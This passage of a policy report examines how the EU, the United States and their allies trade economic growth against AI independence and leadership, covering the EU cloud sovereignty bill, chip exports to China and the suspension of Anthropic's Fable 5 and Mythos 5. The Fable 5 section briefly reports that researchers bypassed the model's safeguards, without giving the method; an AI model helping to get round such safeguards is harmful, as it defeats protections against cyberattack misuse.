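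If the government decides that the notes are irrelevant to public order, level 1 is enough and an American company's European subsidiary can bid. It might choose level 2 if a leak would be serious but doctors could type their own notes during an interruption. It might choose level 3 if the emergency department relied on the same system for patients' records, because an interruption could then kill patients.

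At level 3 the hospital could hire a European cloud company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. If that company instead sent the recordings to an American developer's model, the developer would probably count as a subcontractor and have to pass the same tests. When comparing bids for an innovative AI system, the hospital would also have to give bidders credit for contributing to Europe's cloud and AI industry, but under the bill this credit must not determine who wins the contract.

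If the hospital already used an American cloud that did not meet the requirements, it would have at most 12 months to move. Exceptions apply where no reasonable alternative exists, a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

France has already faced this choice with its Health Data Hub, a store of medical data for research. Its data protection authority and courts concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft could run it. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider. A hospital might use the exception for a few years and then lose it as European services improve.

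The bill does not bind hospitals yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, are still negotiating, and adoption is planned for late 2027, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). On that timetable, the risk assessments would be due around the end of 2028, and a hospital might keep its American cloud until about the end of 2029. In November 2026, members of Parliament argued that the act should both give Europe more control and help its technology industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

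The bill lets private hospitals and other private companies in critical sectors carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make these compulsory.

### Data centres, chips and open software

CADA also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity to roughly 37 gigawatts in five to seven years. Governments would designate "acceleration zones" where developers receive permits within 12 months. American companies could build there too, and Blancato warns that the zones could strengthen the position of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Commission expects these three companies to account for 65 percent of Europe's data-centre demand by 2028. The electricity grid may prevent fast growth regardless of who builds. Data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and a halt on new grid connections in Dublin has reportedly stalled €8–10 billion of investment.

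The Commission published CADA as part of a Technological Sovereignty Package. The package's other bill, Chips Act 2.0, supports a European factory for advanced AI chips and is meant to help European chipmakers find customers. It follows an earlier act that mainly subsidised factories and had little success. Blancato expects only a modest effect on manufacturing, because Europe's share of world production has remained at 8 to 10 percent since the 1990s. A strategy on open-source software encourages public bodies to adopt programs that no single vendor controls, and a roadmap for the energy sector covers using AI in electricity grids and connecting data centres to them.

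These measures serve different meanings of sovereignty.

| Measure | Main aim | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data in the EU | Legal authority over data | US law still reaches American parent companies |
| Blocking foreign access and shut-offs | Legal authority and security of supply | Applies only from level 2 |
| Excluding foreign control | Legal authority, security of supply and home-grown industry | Covers a small share of contracts |
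| Credit for European technology in tenders | Home-grown industry | Must not decide the contract |
| Data-centre zones | Growth and local capacity | Open to American companies |
| Chips Act 2.0 | Security of supply and home-grown industry | New factories take years to build |
| Open-source strategy | Security of supply | Encourages adoption but does not require it |

Protecting European rules gets the least direct help. The closest measure bars providers at level 2 and above from applying foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept as legitimate, but it would not protect the EU's AI or competition laws from American trade threats.

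### Where independence costs growth

Independence and growth sometimes go together. The French AI developer Mistral has warned that a lack of data centres could hold back AI in Europe. Building more would help whether the motive was economic or strategic.

They conflict when a public body has to give up a better service. Amazon offers about 200 cloud services, while the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway offer about 80 each. The European Commission finds that the European services are equal in quality but less well integrated, and that the gaps include platforms for building AI. These gaps will be hard to close. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while OVHcloud's total capital spending for its 2025 financial year was €361 million. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* raises the concern that certified providers won't match the hyperscalers'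 computing clusters, even though European researchers need the capacity now.

It is less clear that European services cost more. One report that the Commission cites finds them five to ten times cheaper than those of the dominant companies. But customers who combine services from several suppliers have to pay for the extra work, and cheap storage doesn't help a hospital that needs an AI platform. Dependence can also be expensive. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of many, some users reported price rises of 800 to 1,500 percent.

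The cost of moving systems is more definite. A medium-sized municipality would pay between €4.7 million and €6 million over five years to transfer about 30 percent of its systems, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. A ministry would pay between €16.6 million and €18.6 million. The Commission expects the benefits of the whole package to exceed its costs. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, asked the Commission to put migration costs in the summary table because they affect the total.

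In another part of its AI policy, the EU has clearly put growth first. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament's first report on the revision made only minor amendments, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. The delay gives companies of any nationality more time to comply, but the people the duties are meant to protect must wait longer for that protection. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but European companies had their own reasons to want it.

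The Commission is also putting more emphasis on using AI in industry than on building frontier models. An annex to CADA lists eight "grand challenges" for research and investment. One is to develop frontier models. Others concern robots, factories, public services, and industrial models that companies train together without sharing secrets. The bill would also give priority frontier projects access to computing power, but the list suggests that the Commission sees better opportunities for Europe in car plants and hospitals than in competing with the leading American laboratories.

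### France, Germany and their neighbours

France began to call for European cloud champions more than five years ago, but Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark resisted because they preferred open markets. By 2026 most of the northern sceptics had come to agree with France, according to Propp.

France has gone furthest in turning the idea into rules. Its SecNumCloud scheme certifies cloud services that may hold sensitive public data. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that CADA extends ideas from that scheme to the whole EU. The French government is also replacing American video-conferencing software with its own open-source system, Visio, and wants public buyers to favour European suppliers openly.

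Germany prefers a more inclusive approach than France. Its federal government set up a company, ZenDiS, to develop open-source software for public offices, including the office suite openDesk. An SAP subsidiary, Delos Cloud, has also developed a cloud based on Microsoft technology for German public bodies. The two countries differ less in practice than in their speeches, since France also lets joint ventures between European and American companies qualify for SecNumCloud.

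Other countries have acted when a particular service was at stake. The Dutch government cited the CLOUD Act when it blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, whose cloud supports the system that 16.5 million Dutch people use to prove their identity online. Finland postponed a plan to move its election management system to Amazon's cloud.

CADA leans towards Germany's position because it contains no explicit requirement to buy European. Blancato attributes the omission to fear of American retaliation. Parliament or the Council could still add such a requirement.

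### How much independence to buy

The argument for selective independence is that replacing everything would be expensive. Europe could pay for control where spying or a sudden interruption would do the most harm, and buy the best foreign service elsewhere. A town's library catalogue doesn't need the same protection as its police records. CERRE's advice against building a European digital empire and CADA's four levels follow similar reasoning.

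*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that CADA is likely to preserve the status quo because it treats dependence as a problem of information security. A risk assessment can identify a database that needs better protection, but it won't by itself create a European competitor to Amazon. By contrast, industry associations representing technology companies from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked EU governments to revise the bill so that it does not discriminate against key trading partners.

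Companies also complain that nobody has defined sovereignty. The Commission partly agrees, writing in its impact assessment that unclear and inconsistent definitions make it harder for European providers to market themselves as sovereign. CADA's criteria are much more precise than the Joint Research Centre's definition. A company can use them to find out whether it needs EU citizens on its staff or a plan for replacing foreign software. But the criteria define only a sovereign cloud service, not how many chips, models or engineers Europe needs to be sovereign in AI.

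That gap matters most for frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks Europe's reliance on American ones, and *Europe 2031* warns that Europe could lose access to them. A hospital that loses its American cloud can move its files to a European one, slowly and at some expense, but if it loses the only model that does a job well, it may have no replacement. Selective independence therefore works better for storage than for the most advanced AI, unless Europe keeps an acceptable substitute ready. An open-weight model on European servers might be good enough for medical notes but not for defending a power grid against attackers with a better model.

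Building a frontier model would be expensive insurance, and the model might still be second-rate. But advocates of selective independence have to explain what Europe would do if access to American models were interrupted, because buying the best one doesn't provide a fallback.

### What Europe would sacrifice

The test for China was whether the government would accept a smaller lead in AI to protect another aim. Europe has no lead over the United States to give up, so its equivalent sacrifice is weaker or more expensive AI, or slower progress towards the frontier.

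The Commission is willing to ask for such a sacrifice, within narrow limits. It estimates that about 70 percent of public contracts need only level 1, and that foreign-controlled providers would be shut out of at most about 11 percent. OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15 percent of Europe's public procurement to be closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size. The Commission hopes to double European providers' market share to 30 percent. Even if public bodies accounted for an illustrative third of the cloud market, 11 percent of their spending would be less than 4 percent of the total. European providers would have to win most of the added market share from customers who remained free to choose Amazon.

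The exception for disproportionate cost explicitly limits the priority given to sovereignty. China does not exempt providers of public chatbots from its ban on subversive content when compliance is too expensive. The Commission seems to put cost ahead of sovereignty in most of the public sector, but not in defence and a few other sensitive services. The delay to the AI Act suggests that the EU also puts growth ahead of enforcing some of its AI rules on time.

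A two-factor model would leave out the Commission's willingness to pay for protection against foreign access and shut-offs. Realists could reply that dependence makes Europe weaker, and the bill, which is still a proposal, can't settle that argument because it would require almost no sacrifice at the frontier. Better evidence will come when governments assign their hospitals, courts and police to levels and start paying for migration. If most governments then invoke the exceptions, Europe values independence less than its leaders claim.

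## How does the United States weigh economic gain against its lead?

Unlike Europe, the United States has a lead in AI that it could sell. American companies design the chips that Chinese laboratories most want, and each sale earns money but adds to China's computing power. Officials in Washington describe almost everything they do about AI as part of a race, by which they can mean either a contest for customers that makes the country richer or a contest to build the most capable systems before China does. Most policies help in both contests, and only a few help in one while hurting the country's position in the other.

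### What the AI Action Plan promises

At the start of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump writes that AI could "spark entirely new industries", and in the next sentence he calls global technological dominance a national security imperative. Secretary of State Marco Rubio combined the two aims in *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), saying the country had to dominate AI "to promote prosperity and protect our economic and national security". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reads the plan mainly as a bid for supremacy over China.

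The White House predicts a new industrial revolution but sets no target for growth or employment. It expects private companies to supply most of the investment, and offers them faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, but its measures on jobs are modest. Hujber's summary for the innovation group SSTI lists training in AI skills, retraining, and a new research hub to study AI's effect on the labour market.

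The plan is clearest about market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a situation in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two countries can both grow, but one can gain a larger share of the world's AI market only if other countries' shares shrink. A government that pursues market share therefore cares about relative gains even when its motive is commercial.

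| Part of the plan | Serves growth? | Serves the lead over China? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining workers and studying job losses | Yes | Hardly |
| Faster permits for data centres and power plants | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer regulations | Yes, if the public still trusts AI | Yes |
| Exporting complete American AI systems | Yes | Yes, if buyers would otherwise choose Chinese ones |
| Tighter enforcement of chip export controls | No, it costs sales | Yes |

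### How much growth comes from AI?

Economists usually measure AI's contribution to growth from the national accounts, which divide growth among consumption, investment, government spending and trade. If a $30 trillion economy raises its investment in AI by $300 billion in a year, that adds one percentage point to growth. But if $200 billion of the new equipment comes from Taiwan and other countries, those imports are subtracted, and the net contribution is a third of a point. If investment stays at the new level the following year, it adds nothing further, because growth depends on the increase in investment.

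The best-known estimate comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. Without that investment, he found, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

The 92 percent figure is easy to misuse. Furman's categories include ordinary office computers and software, and his calculation does not subtract imports. He also noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown faster. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, put the net contribution of AI investment in 2025 at roughly zero, largely because of imports. These estimates cover 2025. Spending has risen a great deal since, though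 some of it goes to data centres abroad.

Even if Hatzius is right, builders and electricians would lose work at once if AI spending fell suddenly, and shareholders would lose much more. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. At that value, a 7 percent fall wipes out $350 billion, some of it from Americans' pensions. Its shares fell by more than 7 percent in one day in November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026).

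The AI boom's demand for electricity has won it both supporters and opponents. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. New power plants bring investment to the places where they are built, but households may have to help pay for them through their electricity bills.

### Selling chips to China

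Growth and the lead conflict directly when an American company wants to sell advanced chips to China. The United States has restricted such sales since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, then tightened the rules several times, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). On 8 December 2025, however, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

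BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It would now judge each application to export H200 chips to China individually, whereas it had previously presumed denial. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its share. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so it has to enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays a 25 percent tariff when it does. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government chose a tariff because American law forbids it to charge for export licences. Chips that stay in the country to support American industry are exempt, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises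 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

The government earned little from the chip sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government's 25% share of that is $600 million, which covers less than an hour of federal spending. Helping Nvidia and calming relations with Beijing are more plausible motives than revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, and Trump made the concession after trade talks and a summit with President Xi.

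Defenders of the sales deny that the sales gave up any of the lead. Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because a ban gives China a reason to build its own. Every chip Alibaba buys from Nvidia is one it does not buy from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money and experience to catch up. Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a "disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS wrote in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales were meant "to strengthen national security".

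Critics reply that China's laboratories lack computing power more than anything else. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain banned, but the H200 is good for training models and no Chinese chip matches all its abilities. Critics also worry about some of the buyers. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved customers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

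The United States approved the transactions, but few chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS's tables, dated 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. By November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). A few large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

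### Did the sales keep China dependent?

The argument about dependence works only if Chinese companies buy American chips in place of Chinese ones. Chinese companies clearly want to. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. But Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could have only limited numbers of H200s for training models, and that they should prefer Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

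This is close to the worst result for Sacks's argument. China would use American chips for the job that its own chips do badly, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and its other chipmakers. This was not a surprise, because Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 when BIS issued the January rule, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The administration pressed on anyway, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later pushed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

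China's refusal of the chips is also better evidence of its priorities than anything in its five-year plan. Its laboratories are short of computing power, yet its government turned away hundreds of thousands of useful chips to protect a domestic industry. It accepted a weaker position in AI over the next few years to gain independence later.

China's refusal kept the damage to the United States small. Had China accepted every approved chip, the American lead in computing capacity would have shrunk by much more, and the US government's willingness to let that happen shows its preferences.

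### The November reversal

American policy changed direction again in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced chips if it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

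BIS now treats the computing power a Chinese company rents abroad as "significant" if it reaches 12 million points on the agency's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Earlier in the year, BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips to Alibaba alone. If those were all H200s, they would provide about 99 times the threshold amount.

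The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. That is about five or six times what the licensed H200 sales would bring in a year at their autumn rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who was then running the company, expects no fall in total revenue because other customers are waiting for its newer chips. If she's right, the government gave up little income in November, but it also had little to gain from the H200 sales, at least while Nvidia could sell everything it made.

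On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned days earlier in a scandal that raised security concerns, and he returned on 23 November after Trump intervened. Nvidia's board concluded that his return posed no risk to national security, but lawmakers in both parties disagreed and called for tighter controls. The next, Democratic-led Congress is likely to pursue them, while the White House wants steady relations with Beijing, according to The Star's *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026).

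### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025, three days after he announced the H200 sales, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. Trump also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can.

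Supporters of the order say that making companies follow 50 sets of rules would stop them from growing and let China catch up. Both arguments lead to the same policy, so the order doesn't show whether growth or the lead over China matters more.

Trump's order targets state AI regulation in general, whereas a narrower one might have shown whether he puts growth or the lead first. Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, which the order criticises by name, mostly affects companies that use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Removing it would help adoption and growth but do little for frontier models. Laws in California and New York apply to the developers of the most powerful models, so removing those would do more for the lead, if it helped at all. The order's exception for child safety suggests a limit to both aims, since few politicians want to tell parents that innovation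 matters more than protecting their children.

### Neutral chatbots for the government

Trump has also tried to influence what AI systems output. In July 2025, on the day the White House published the Action Plan, he signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to give truthful and ideologically neutral answers. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's idea of neutrality is itself a political position, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out.

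China's rules on chatbots also contain political requirements, but they reach much further.

| | American order | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Language models that federal agencies buy | AI services that the public uses |
| Political requirement | Neutrality, as the administration defines it | Socialist core values, no incitement to subversion |
| Check | Contract terms and documents from the seller | Tests and clearance before launch |
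| Penalty | Loss of the contract and the cost of replacing the model | No launch, or suspension |

An American company that ignores the order can still sell the same chatbot to 300 million other people, and the chatbot can criticise the president. A rule like China's for public chatbots would probably not survive a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order may still have some effect outside government, because training a separate model for federal agencies is expensive. A company that wants their business might make its only model more acceptable to whoever is in power.

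The order barely weakens the American lead, because agencies can exempt national security systems, just as China exempts research from its content rules. Each government has kept its political requirements away from the work it considers most strategic. But the American order pleases the administration's supporters, and a different president could quickly repeal it, so it doesn't show a concern with regime security in the Chinese sense.

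### Who wanted a race?

These aims may have originated outside the government. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer traces such appeals back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

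Companies have also used the race with China to fight regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, a political fund launched by the firm and OpenAI's president raised more than $100 million. Several of Trump's advisers came from the same circle of investors and companies.

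This evidence shows that companies promoted the idea of a race and had money at stake, but not that officials would have thought differently without them. China had announced its own ambition to lead the world in AI, and that was enough to worry American generals without any prompting from companies. The companies also used the race to argue for opposing policies, with Anthropic favoring stricter chip controls and Nvidia favoring more chip sales. Since both made the race argument, it can't explain why officials would side with one over the other, but access to the president might. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research groups that shaped the earlier controls.

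If Moravcsik is right that states take their preferences from the groups that capture them, an aim that began with a company's lobbying is still a real state aim and can guide a negotiator. But it may not last, because a preference that depends on Huang's friendship with one president is weaker than one both parties share. Many people in both parties would currently rather protect the lead than sell the chips.

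### Where the United States draws the line

The Trump administration was willing to give up some of the United States' computing advantage for export revenue and better relations with China. It licensed the H200 for sale there, provided that American customers came first, but did not allow sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips. When Chinese companies gained access to those chips by renting them abroad, it blocked that access despite the lost sales. It had already made an American developer withdraw a leading model in June 2026.

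The H200 decision is only moderate evidence against the two-factor model, because some officials may have believed that the sales would preserve the lead. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and to someone with that view, selling a few hundred thousand older chips is a small risk. The decision may therefore partly reflect a difference in beliefs. The hurry to approve more sales after China had begun to refuse the chips is harder to explain, because by then the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales was not developing.

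## How do alliances and dependence enter the calculation?

In November 2026, the US government stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad and began to require licences for many advanced chips going to Singapore, a close security partner. Washington wants friendly countries to build on American AI, but it also wants to decide who may use the best of it. Those countries want access but worry about relying on technology that another government can take away.

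### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder argued that after states form an alliance, each still has to decide how firmly to support the other. A state fears abandonment, in which its ally changes sides, cancels the treaty or fails to help when needed. It also fears entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Firm support makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, because it may encourage the ally to take risks. Keeping some distance has the opposite effects.

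In Snyder's account, the choice depends heavily on which ally needs the other more. A very dependent state will risk entrapment to avoid abandonment. Policy towards the adversary also matters, because a state that conciliates it may make an ally suspect a deal at the ally's expense. Snyder thought outright abandonment unlikely during the Cold War, since both superpowers needed to keep their main allies.

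A government can partly abandon an ally by withholding AI, even while keeping every treaty. The United States could leave its troops in Germany, for example, but deny German banks the model they need to find flaws in their software. Allies also risk entrapment, or being drawn into a partner's conflict, which has already happened in the chip industry. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2023 after American pressure, and their companies bore part of the cost of a US-led contest.

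### Control through networks

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why some states can cut others off from networks of finance and information. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

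SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment messages, shows how states can use a hub that others depend on to monitor them or cut them off. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the EU. Besides the hub's location, this power depends on whether a state has laws and agencies that can make the company running the hub obey.

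| | What the state can see | How it can cut others off | How soon users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models run by their developer** | Users' requests, if the developer stores them and the law gives the state access | It orders the developer to close accounts | Within hours |
| **Chips** | Buyers and quantities, from licence applications | It refuses export licences | Slowly, because delivered chips keep working |
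| **Cloud services** | Customers' data, through legal orders to the provider | It bans the provider from serving them | Within hours or days |

A downloaded open-weight model has no hub of this kind, since the user already has a copy. The chip industry has several, some of them in allied countries. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the industry's supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those governments could cause American companies serious trouble, but they would also hurt their own exporters and anger the United States, which helps defend them.

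### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered better than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations. The EU negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

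On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped check Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Amazon researchers then found a way around those safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior US officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

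Anthropic had to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order could apply to employees in Anthropic's American offices as well as customers abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

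The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the Amazon discovery was the reason, and argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same software flaws. One of them, the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one working attack the Amazon researchers had obtained. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept Fable 5 from British and Japanese engineers while doing little to stop an attacker who already had Kimi.

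Outsiders disagreed about the government's purpose. AI Frontiers suggested that officials might have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls as the quickest legal means. In that case, the effect on allies was incidental. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) interpreted the order as part of the containment of China, intended partly to stop Chinese developers from training their own models on Fable 5's answers. Under that interpretation, the government could have exempted its allies but did not.

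### How other governments reacted

The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the shutdown showed that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy, not as a friend and ally", according to The Edge Singapore. Aura Salla, another member of the Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because of the cybersecurity risks.

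Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In India, the order revived a debate over whether to build frontier models at home. The technology executives Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran preferred to focus on applications, according to Outlook Business.

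Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. On the sidelines, delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the summit ended with a promise to coordinate more closely on AI while talks about the exemption continued.

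On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more requests that were harmless. The company also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

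Britain faced a similar problem in September, when the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An official explained that American systems should be secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

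### What American access is worth now

The direct damage was probably small. Most European businesses could use another model for a few weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considers comparable to Fable 5, stayed available. AI Frontiers correctly predicted that access would return, partly because Anthropic could hardly develop new models without its foreign staff.

A short interruption can still change a long-term decision. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year to a foreign electricity company, an open-weight model is worth 8, and a sudden cut-off of the American model would cost the company 20. The company should choose the American model only if it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 10 percent (the extra value of 2 divided by the loss of 20). If the open-weight model's value rises to 9, the limit drops to 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate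 why access to American models is a strong inducement only while those models are much better than the alternatives and customers trust the supply.

The June order made a cut-off seem more likely but did not change the quality of the models. The French AI and Digital Council thinks data centres in France may help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a shutdown. CADA, the EU's cloud bill, addresses the same danger for public bodies.

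The order also made allies more aware of how much they wanted the models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed for access, and other G7 governments were interested in the trusted-partner scheme. American access therefore kept much of its value as a reward, although promises of future access became somewhat less valuable. How much less is uncertain, because there is little evidence yet of how many customers changed suppliers.

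### Supplying allies and denying them

The order conflicted with the administration's own export policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an order meant to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Each group must name its target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. The exporters must still follow American export controls.

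Such a package could suit a country that has money and electricity but few engineers. It would also make that country dependent on American suppliers at every layer. If the US government later withdrew permission for the model, the customer might keep the building and the chips but lose the service it bought them for.

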